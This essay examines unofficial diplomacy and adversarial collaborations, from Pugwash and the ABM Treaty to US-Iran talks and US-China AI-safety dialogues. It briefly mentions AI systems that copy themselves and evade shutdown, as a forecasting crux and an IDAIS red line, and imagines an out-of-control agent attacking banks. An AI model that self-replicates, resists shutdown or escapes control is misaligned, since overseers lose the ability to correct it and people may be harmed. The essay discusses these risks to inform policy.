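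The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. This time it used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the sources of their disagreement. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned specialist 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gives the median forecasts, in which "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a collapse of civilisation.

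| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping events | 2450 | 2045 |

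The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The debate may have caused little of even that small change, as many participants did not credit the arguments for their change of view. The study ran soon after the release of GPT-4 and had no control group, so news about AI could also have changed participants' views.

The two groups also looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would shift their forecasts the most and would mostly be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group said years of progress without one would reassure them.

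However, learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The groups were mostly uncertain about different things, so evidence that settled one side's doubts often wouldn't resolve the other's. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species after a more intelligent one arrived. Even a good argument is unlikely to disprove either assumption in eight weeks.

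Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are well informed, but it means that everyone in a camp may wait for the others to do so first. It also suggests that the re-entry problem begins during the dialogue.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the study, has a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Those limits may be partly specific to this group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants, who may therefore have been unusually committed to their view. The participants also never met in person. But a developer's executives would have at least as much reason not to change their minds, and few critics will get 80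 hours of their time.

### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

The essay *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued instead that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

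The statement lists 11 points of agreement. All five think AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share human values. They want independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry's work. They would not let current AI control critical systems, and they think a rapid, secret jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

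Their main disagreement remained. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, will more likely than not arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require long experience in the real world as well as laboratory work, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides also disagree about how far society could control very capable AI without first solving the problem of its values.

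Some of the 11 points of agreement are also weak. All five accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology, but for Narayanan and Kapoor that only means that their theory would have failed. Elsewhere they agree only that something is "possible", which is a weak commitment.

Private conversation played a part in the statement. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

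The participants had not persuaded one another of much. The *AI 2027* team had pushed back their forecasts for strong AGI by two to four years since April, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model. The workshop seems to have uncovered existing agreement, which is still useful because their public exchanges had obscured it. The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, had called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly talked past them and had picked the wrong cruxes.

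The two writers preferred moderated conversations, which they had tried eight to ten times in a year. Talking live made it easier to understand each other, and knowing that someone would edit the conversation before publication made it easier to ask stupid questions. This is a good argument for temporary privacy, though they are judging a format they enjoy. They were also freer than a company's representatives, since neither camp had a product to protect or a board to consult.

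The statement promised more joint work on ways to tell which future was arriving. In 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 others launched CRUX, a project that tests AI systems on real-world tasks. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists the people behind the paper, and none of them wrote *AI 2027*. CRUX looks like one side's project, though the two camps may be working together elsewhere.

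### When nobody changes position

Organisers often say that a dialogue was worthwhile even though nobody changed position. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said that someone had updated their views, about a quarter said that nobody had, and the rest gave complicated answers. The most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much: "They just open them a little wider." Another said that the data had supported their own model, so the other team probably needed to change but was "slow to come around."

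Most of these scholars had finished and published their projects, and nobody who had abandoned one replied to the survey. Their deeper understanding is also self-reported. The Forecasting Research Institute had firmer evidence because its two groups summarised each other's arguments, and it judged that they did this well. But the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

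Understanding the other side is most useful when it shows people a step that both sides can support for different reasons. *AI 2027* supports independent audits out of fear of superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor support them too, although they think that fear is misplaced. Understanding can also stop people from wasting effort. A campaigner who learns that a company is withholding its tests for security reasons can stop accusing it of hiding embarrassing results and press for confidential audits instead.

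This defence of dialogue still works better for scholars than for companies and their critics. When two psychologists fail to agree about a theory, neither has won, but if a developer and its critics understand each other perfectly and neither changes position, the developer goes on releasing models, as it wanted to. Dialogue is also a greater burden on the critics. The typical sceptic in the institute's study spent the equivalent of two working weeks on it, and a small campaign group whose director did the same would have two weeks less for lobbying and lawsuits.

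## How ideas travel from unofficial talks to policy

People who take part in private talks can rarely put a new idea into practice themselves. An official or executive has to hear the idea, see some advantage in it and have the power to act on it. The process can therefore take years, and it leaves few records. Most dialogues probably never lead to a change in policy.

### Kaye's three stages

*Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Kaye, 2005) examines security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia and describes the transfer of ideas from unofficial talks to policy as a three-stage process.

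The first is socialisation, in which a small group of well-connected people learn new concepts and find out what the other side fears. Before the 1990s few specialists in either region knew the basics of arms control, such as how one country can check that another is keeping an agreement. The dialogues taught enough of them to form sizeable expert communities. Participants also learned about each other. An Israeli academic who had met Iranians unofficially thought their fear of an Israeli attack sounded genuine. But meeting a Syrian convinced another Israeli that the gap between the two sides was unbridgeable.

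Participants don't have to become friends. Kaye points to France and Germany, which began to cooperate after the Second World War because French leaders thought it served France. Warmer feelings came after decades of working together.

In the second stage, filtering, participants adapt an idea from elsewhere until people at home regard it as their own. They also have to spread it beyond the talks, to journalists, members of parliament and campaign groups. For example, Canada and Australia proposed an Asian security conference modelled on the European one. People in South-East Asia found the model too Western and proposed their own version, the ASEAN Regional Forum, which began in 1994.

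The last stage is transmission, in which officials turn the idea into policy. Kaye thinks this needs a "mentor", an official who adopts the idea and has the power to carry it out. The mentor must also expect to gain from it, both at home and abroad.

These stages fit a company fairly well. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI developer leaves a private workshop convinced that outsiders should test models before release. Colleagues may dismiss this as something campaigners want, so the researcher presents it as a way to catch faults before customers do. The researcher then needs the support of an executive who can delay a launch.

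### How ideas reach decision-makers

The simplest route is for participants to brief officials they know. Christiansen describes retired Indian and Pakistani officials at talks in Bangkok who all understood that the others would brief former colleagues, some of them still in senior posts. A Jordanian participant told Kaye of briefing up to 50 officials about unofficial meetings. Such briefings need almost no resources, but they depend on whom the participants know. Inclusive Peace (2023), which studied Yemen and Syria through 24 interviews and three workshops, offers organisers a framework for planning what to transfer, to whom and how.

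Participants can also carry ideas into government by taking office. India and Bangladesh had long quarrelled over the Farakka Barrage, an Indian dam that diverts water from the Ganges before it reaches Bangladesh. In 1996, two men who had taken part in unofficial talks between the countries became ministers. I. K. Gujral became India's foreign minister, and S. A. M. S. Kibria became Bangladesh's finance minister. The two countries signed a treaty on sharing the water that December. Kaye credits the treaty in large part to these appointments, but both men took office because their countries had just changed governments, and the new governments might have settled the dispute anyway.

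Some groups write their ideas down. Members of the Neemrana dialogue between Indians and Pakistanis drafted a paper on options for Kashmir and gave it to both governments. A Jordanian who wrote a study with an Israeli believed that it influenced the security section of the 1994 peace treaty between their countries. Participants have an obvious motive to believe this, and Kaye considers such direct influence the exception.

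The slowest route is a change in general expert opinion. Once most of a leader's advisers share a view, the leader may adopt it without knowing that it came from a meeting abroad, which makes this route the hardest to trace.

### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) destroys an incoming nuclear missile before it lands. In the 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union were developing ABM systems. American scientists came to think that these systems, though they seemed purely defensive, would make nuclear war more likely.

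One concern was that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The cheapest way to counter a defence is to build enough warheads that some are sure to get through, so both sides would end up with larger arsenals.

The other was the danger in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. The defence is almost useless against a full attack, since 900 warheads get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads on the ground, its defence can stop the 100 that remain. The defence therefore gives each side more reason to fire first if it thinks war is coming.

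American specialists worked out this argument among themselves, and their own government eventually adopted it. The Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957, spread it to the Soviet Union. When the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. By 1964 the Americans were proposing a treaty to limit ABM systems, according to an article in Physics Today by von Hippel, a physicist who later took part in such talks.

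The Soviet scientists were hard to persuade. The head of their Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964, though sources differ about his views. He was more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans, and two Americans who knew him thought those meetings were the reason.

Much of the persuading happened away from the conferences. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired a smaller group called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and member, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group met at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, among other places. Jeremy Stone, later executive director of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the treaty, according to von Hippel (2013). The conferences still mattered because the scientists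 had got to know each other there.

These meetings probably did more than American journals could have. Soviet scientists could read the case against ABMs in print, but the American writers based it on American interests. In person, Americans could explain why a treaty would also benefit the Soviet Union, hear objections and try again a few months later. Soviet scientists also had more reason to believe colleagues they had known for years than officials from an enemy government.

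The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case that all this influenced Soviet policy in *Unarmed Forces*, his study of transnational peace movements from the Khrushchev era to Gorbachev's. The Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal or institutional links to the small group that decided arms control policy, which included the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders took notice. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December.

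One Soviet participant was a KGB agent, who may have reported directly to the top leadership. This may have helped the talks' ideas reach policymakers. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, points out that spying on a dialogue can speed its ideas through a government.

It is much less clear what the scientists told the leaders. Hardly any record survives of them appealing directly to Brezhnev or Kosygin about ABMs, but Soviet policy-making was so secret that the lack of records proves little. Soviet officials did use the American argument, in public and in private talks with the Americans, which suggests that somebody had explained it to them. But they may have used it simply because they expected the Americans to like it.

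The leaders had other reasons to want a treaty. In June 1967, Kosygin rejected American officials' case for limiting missile defences at a summit in New Jersey. By the time formal talks began in 1969, he and Brezhnev wanted an arms control success to improve relations with Washington. American officials kept making their case during the talks. Soviet ABM projects had also gone badly, so the leaders may have concluded that the technology would not work, in which case they would have given up very little by signing a treaty.

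The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It limited each side to two missile defense sites, which they cut to one in 1974, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Six claims and the evidence for them

Evangelista argues that none of the other motives was decisive, so the scientists' arguments were needed. A later case study of the same evidence was less conclusive, rating two possibilities about equally likely. Either the leaders' technical advisers had all given up on missile defence, and there would have been a treaty with or without the scientists, or some still believed in it, and the scientists' advice was crucial. The study also used the treaty to test six claims that supporters make for Track II dialogues.

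| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues produce new policy ideas | No positive evidence | The Americans brought the argument with them |
| Dialogues change participants' policy preferences | Strong | Soviet scientists became more sceptical of ABMs after meeting Americans |
| Those changes would not have happened otherwise | Weak | Few other places to talk existed, but some Soviet citizens reached the same view by themselves |
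| Participants change policy by taking ideas to their governments | Weak | Access was good, but direct evidence of advice is thin |
| Dialogues share information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships | The scientists came to trust each other, but the governments did not use the talks to reveal their plans |
| Dialogues improve policy by finding solutions that both sides accept | Weak | The treaty helped relations but probably did little directly to slow the arms race |

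The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prevented little. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly afterwards, and neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had been about to build a defence against a full attack. But the treaty was part of the two countries' first arms control deal, which made later deals easier.

The study still counted the treaty as a "big win" for Track II, which seems fair only in a limited sense. A roughly even chance of having tipped a major treaty is excellent value for the cost of some conferences and air fares, but it leaves a roughly even chance that the talks made no difference to Soviet policy. The study chose Pugwash because it looked like a great success, so the case shows what dialogue may achieve at its best and is weak evidence about the average dialogue.

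The Americans arrived with an argument and spent years repeating it to people trusted by their own leaders. This also weakens the usual picture of private talks as a place where opponents invent solutions together. Campaigners who meet an AI developer may likewise do better to bring one well-tested proposal than to hope a good one emerges from the discussion.

### The unofficial US-Iran talks

Participants in the US-Iran dialogue of 2002 to 2008 passed ideas to policymakers more deliberately. The group, which the United Nations Association of the United States helped to convene, met 14 times, mostly in Stockholm. According to Slim, the American participants briefed the State Department, the White House's National Security Council, Congress and both presidential campaigns. The Iranians sent reports to the offices of the president and the supreme leader, among others. US officials often gave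 the group questions to discuss, and participants took the answers back. One American said that the Bush administration had expected the Iranian government to collapse, and that the group convinced key officials the government would survive.

The group approved its joint paper in August 2005, the month Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president of Iran. The Iranian participants' contacts were in the previous government, so they lost much of their access. They tried to recruit prominent conservatives, who seem to have thought it too risky to join. On 1 September the Americans discussed the paper with senior State Department officials, but the two governments had no formal talks in which to use it.

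Three of the Americans, William Luers, Thomas Pickering and Jim Walsh, then made some of the ideas public in a March 2008 proposal on the nuclear dispute in The New York Review of Books. Allen and colleagues compared the proposal with an April 2013 report by a group called The Iran Project, an August 2013 article by the same three men, and the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013.

The agreement closely resembles the earlier proposals in places. The April report suggested that Iran stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade than the level power stations need, and go no higher than 5 per cent. Iran accepted that limit in the November agreement. The August article suggested a trial period in which each side would show it was keeping its word, and the agreement ran for a renewable six months.

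This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because official negotiators had already asked Iran in 2012 to end 20 per cent enrichment, and any expert asked to design a deal would have proposed limits, inspections and sanctions relief. A better sign of influence would be an unusual idea that appeared first in the unofficial talks and then in the agreement. The interim agreement left out the 2008 article's most distinctive idea, that Iran should make nuclear fuel only as part of a multinational arrangement.

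The talks probably contributed more through the people who took part. Puneet Talwar, who had attended Track II meetings, later worked on Iran at the White House and took part in both the official negotiations and a secret backchannel. He and Zarif, the Iranian foreign minister, therefore both knew something about the other side's limits before they negotiated. But Zarif became foreign minister because Hassan Rouhani won the June 2013 presidential election, which the unofficial talks did not influence.

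### Talks with little influence

Direct influence on policy was rare in the Middle Eastern dialogues that Kaye studied, even when participants knew officials well. One group brought together Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians from influential research institutes to discuss nuclear weapons. Israeli officials suspected that Egypt was using it to divide Israeli academics from their government. According to a book on Track II that Kaye cites, the officials tried to persuade the US government to stop funding it. The Israeli participants had access to their government, but it already distrusted the talks.

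Other dialogues failed because of who came, much as the autonomy dilemma would predict. Officials attending in a private capacity often only repeated their governments' positions, while the more open-minded participants already believed in dialogue and mostly talked to people who agreed with them. Leaks in the Middle East also stopped some talks and put participants' careers at risk, which made it hard to win the public support that filtering requires.

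Unofficial talks did somewhat better in South Asia. Some of their ideas, such as measures to reduce the risk of accidental conflict, appeared in the official peace process between India and Pakistan, although neither country changed its basic military policy. South Asia also had more local institutes working on regional security, and a summer school introduced young journalists, officials and scholars to arms control. Through these, ideas could spread after a meeting ended. Even so, fighting around Kargil, in Kashmir, disrupted the unofficial talks in 1999.

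Allen and colleagues expected little from dialogue in Syria, Lebanon and Bahrain, because outside powers such as Iran and Saudi Arabia thought they would gain from continuing the conflicts. A Syrian persuaded in such talks would still have had to convince a government or militia whose foreign backers wanted it to fight. Allen and colleagues recommended narrower subjects, such as access for aid workers, which each side had already accepted in principle. Similarly, a product manager whom critics persuade in private may have no say over a launch that investors are demanding.

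### The statistical evidence

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first large statistical comparison of official, unofficial and combined mediation. According to Allen and colleagues, its data contain 345 instances of unofficial (Track II) diplomacy in 70 conflicts. Official mediation tended to work best, which Böhmelt attributes to governments' greater resources and leverage, but combining the two could be more effective than either alone.

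Mediators do not choose conflicts at random, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Suppose there are 100 conflicts. Whoever mediates, 50 easy ones each have a 60 per cent chance of settlement and 50 hard ones each have a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that combined official and unofficial mediation goes to 40 easy conflicts and 10 hard ones, because governments welcome unofficial help when relations are improving. It will settle about 26 of those 50, or 52 per cent. Official mediation alone gets the other 10 easy conflicts and 40 hard ones, and settles about 14, or 28 per cent. Combined mediation looks nearly twice as good, although the type of mediation made no difference.

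Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model to deal with part of this problem. It estimates two equations together. One predicts which conflicts receive mediation, and the other predicts how well the mediation works. In the textbook version, the expected result for a mediated conflict is

*xβ* + *ρσλ*.

Here *xβ* is the part that the conflict's recorded features explain. The second part corrects for hidden features, such as a leader's private wish for peace, that make both mediation and success more likely. In that part, *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden influences on mediation and those on success, *σ* measures how much the hidden influences on success vary, and *λ* is larger for conflicts that seemed unlikely to receive mediation. If *ρ* is zero, the correction disappears.

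This helps explain why some conflicts get a mediator and others don't, but not why some get both official and unofficial ones, which caused the false result in the invented example. The bias could also make unofficial efforts look worse than they are, because unofficial groups often work on conflicts that governments won't take on, as between the United States and Iran in 2002. Böhmelt studied mediators who intervene in international conflicts, so the results are weak evidence about private talks without a mediator, such as those between a company and its critics. The safest conclusion is that unofficial efforts seem to work better alongside official ones than in place of them.

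### Water and Jerusalem

Comparing a few similar dialogues closely avoids some of these problems. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) examines four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. Water disputes involve more measurable quantities than disputes over Jerusalem, but ideas moved from the talks to official negotiations in similar ways. Organisers relied mainly on influential participants, and the talks influenced the negotiating process, including what negotiators learned, more than its outcome.

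Çuhadar found one successful transfer of ideas from unofficial talks to an outcome. It happened when the organisers carried out their transfer strategy well and two conditions outside their control were met. The negotiators were open to outside information, and the politicians were willing to make a deal.

One barrier was asymmetrical transfer, in which people and ideas from the talks reached one side's negotiators more than the other's. If only one delegation includes people who took part in the dialogue, the other delegation will see a jointly written proposal as its opponent's idea. Talks between a company and a campaign group could easily have this problem. The group's director may attend in person and report to a small staff, while the company sends a policy adviser several levels below the people who make decisions.

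### Access, timing, continuity and a usable idea

The more successful cases share four conditions. The first is access to decision-makers, which can end suddenly. The Iranian participants lost theirs because of an election, and campaigners could lose theirs if a company changes its chief executive or reorganises. Founders Pledge therefore values dialogues that include both main American parties, because at least some participants will still have influence after an election. Critics of a company could similarly get to know its lawyers, engineers and board members as well as the executive who invited them.

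Access is useful mainly during a window of opportunity, when leaders are already looking for a new policy. Some specialists conclude that talks held before then are wasted, but Peter Jones argues in Global Brief that dialogue can help create the window by showing that another policy is possible and training credible people to argue for it. The Pugwash talks partly support this, since the Soviet scientists had heard the argument years before their leaders wanted a treaty. A window also makes a dialogue's influence harder to prove, because if leaders were already close to a decision, the talks may only have given them a better reason for it.

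A group that keeps meeting can wait for an opportunity to influence policy. In Tajikistan, an unofficial dialogue began in 1993, during the civil war. The group agreed principles for negotiation just before official talks opened under the United Nations in April 1994, and three of its members became delegates. It kept meeting during the negotiations, and four members later joined the commission that oversaw the peace agreement. The Cold War scientists' contacts lasted even longer. After Ronald Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. Stone drafted a reply saying they had not, and an invitation followed within weeks.

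When an opportunity comes, officials need an idea they can use at once. The scientists had a specific treaty to propose, and the Tajik group had principles that negotiators could adopt. Better mutual understanding would have been harder to write into an agreement. An AI developer's critics may spend a year in private meetings without getting a decision, then find the company willing to consider almost anything in the week after an accident or a lawsuit. They will do better that week if they already have a two-page proposal covering what the company should do, what it will cost and who has to sign.

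## International dialogues on AI safety

American and Chinese experts had been discussing the security risks of AI in private for about seven years when their presidents agreed in May 2026 to open official talks. By late November the two leaders had met three times and had promised each other a way to report AI accidents. People who organise unofficial talks can reasonably say that they helped prepare for the official ones. But both governments also had other reasons to talk, above all the alarming abilities of new AI models.

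### The unofficial channels

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing hold one of the longest-running dialogues, which covers AI and national security. Two of its American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who had both worked in government, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said that the two governments don't trust each other on these issues, and that the dialogue has lasted because both have an interest in avoiding an accidental war. The organisers don't hide its existence, and Edelman appeared on a public stage in Geneva beside Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua counterpart. But the participants speak only for themselves, so either government can disown any idea that comes out of their meetings.

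Edelman argues for the dialogue on the grounds that officials have no time for 100-hour discussions of a single problem, so they rely on outsiders to work out where policies might overlap. He says unofficial participants may have better ideas than diplomats, but doesn't claim they have better access. Hass added that progress is "very jagged", with several meetings that seem useless followed by a sudden advance. That may well be true, but people could also use it to excuse any series of meetings that achieves nothing.

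Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), who are mainly scientists, talk in private and then publish a signed joint statement. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao helped to convene the first meeting at Ditchley Park, an English country house, in October 2023. The group later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing, in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, partly by reporting incidents to one another.

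These signatures are better evidence of agreement than an anonymous summary would be, because scientists who sign a text have to defend it at home. The signatures don't show that any government agrees.

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of the largest Chinese AI companies, did not take part.

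Their absence probably limited what the meetings could achieve. An American participant who liked a safety test could take it back to a company that might use it within weeks, while most of the Chinese participants could only recommend it to someone else. But the Chinese participants may have had better access to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a "sprawling network" of dialogues run by think tanks and universities. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs several, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies has one on economics that includes AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, attended several on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer. She told NPR that people were franker there because they didn't have to reach a consensus that would become public. She also noticed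 a sense of "shared vulnerability" on both sides.

The American and Chinese governments worry about different things, however, and this affects the unofficial talks too. American officials tend to raise cyberattacks and the possible loss of control over AI, while Chinese officials think more about the stability of their political system and making their own hardware. Participants can therefore agree that AI is dangerous but want to discuss different dangers.

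Wider international meetings often leave out the companies that build AI. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Delegates at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026 discussed a body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Edelman, who was there, pointed out that "intergovernmental" in UN language generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. That made some sense for nuclear weapons, which states control, but private companies develop most advanced AI, so a purely intergovernmental body would have to regulate it without their participation. Edelman also expected international organisations to move even more slowly than governments, which is one reason he thinks US-Chinese talks will continue to lead the global discussion.

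### Why the Geneva talks of May 2024 failed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and never held a second round. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, which stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said both sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

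A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries. The two governments' public accounts of the meeting had little in common. The White House raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry complained about American restrictions.

The two agendas were not aligned beforehand, despite plenty of earlier unofficial work. By May 2024 the Brookings-Tsinghua group had been meeting for almost five years, IDAIS had met twice, and the companies had been to Geneva twice. *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published in January 2024 by Hass and Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, advised the governments on what to discuss.

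The advice may not have reached the diplomats who led China's official delegation, since the Chinese participants in these dialogues were mostly scientists and academics. This would resemble the asymmetrical transfer that Çuhadar found in Israeli-Palestinian talks, where ideas reached one side's negotiators more than the other's. American officials could read the roadmap on the Brookings website, but Chinese diplomats preparing for Geneva may have had little reason to treat it as a shared plan.

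The conflict over chips was also real. Singer wants the United States to keep refusing any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. If Washington takes that view, it is asking China to discuss only the subject Washington cares about. Beijing could understand this and still send diplomats to complain about export controls, because the meeting gave it a chance to.

Better groundwork could therefore have prevented the surprise, but probably not the disagreement. Experts who knew both sides could have told each government whom the other was sending and what it wanted. The governments might then have held two sessions, one on extreme risks and one on trade complaints, or waited until they had something to discuss. Either would have been better than one bad meeting, which made it easier for sceptics on both sides to argue against holding another.

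### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took the subject up again in May 2026. The main official steps since then are these.

| Date | Meeting | What came out of it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi in Beijing | An agreement to hold official talks on AI safety |
| September | Trade negotiators in New York | Discussion of AI alongside economic disputes |
| Late September | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
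| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" for AI and human involvement in major military decisions |

Chow (2026) noted in July, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the governments had announced few details after Beijing. Hass thought the leaders had committed to some progress by mentioning AI in May, since they knew they would meet again in September. As part of the preparation, the two sides unexpectedly discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This may have helped, because negotiators could deal with China's economic complaints separately without ignoring them.

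*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the American and Chinese leaders met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' accounts of the summit side by side. In nearly the same words, both said they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. This was a clear improvement on 2024, because governments produce matching texts only when they have negotiated them.

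According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese text, however, called the technology AI.

If an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent started attacking Chinese banks, a quick warning through the channel could stop Beijing from treating this as a deliberate attack by the United States. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, each side can decide that its own accident is too small to mention. A government may also be reluctant to admit that a company has lost control of a model, since the other side could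 use the warning to find the weakness. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the smaller steps were worthwhile.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a bigger but less detailed promise. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

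The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His account does not specify what counts as a major action or as involvement, which could mean that an officer checks every target or only switches the system on. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

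The rivalry continued throughout. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies must keep their technological lead. The governments had also promised a session of the new AI dialogue in November, which was still due on the 17th. It is unclear whether specialists met separately from the leaders. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

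### What the unofficial talks contributed

China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, told NPR that American officials deliberately used unofficial Track II dialogues to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed military talks, then negotiated those ideas through formal channels. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the military talks.

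Beran was in a position to know, and her claim is limited and specific, which makes it more believable. She has since become the incoming president of the National Committee, so she has an interest in Track II's reputation. Her story is about military communication in general, not AI. The ideas in it began with officials, and the unofficial talks carried them to the other side, which reverses the usual pattern. The two governments might have restored contact anyway, but the talks gave the Americans an easy way to learn which offer China would accept.

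In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level.

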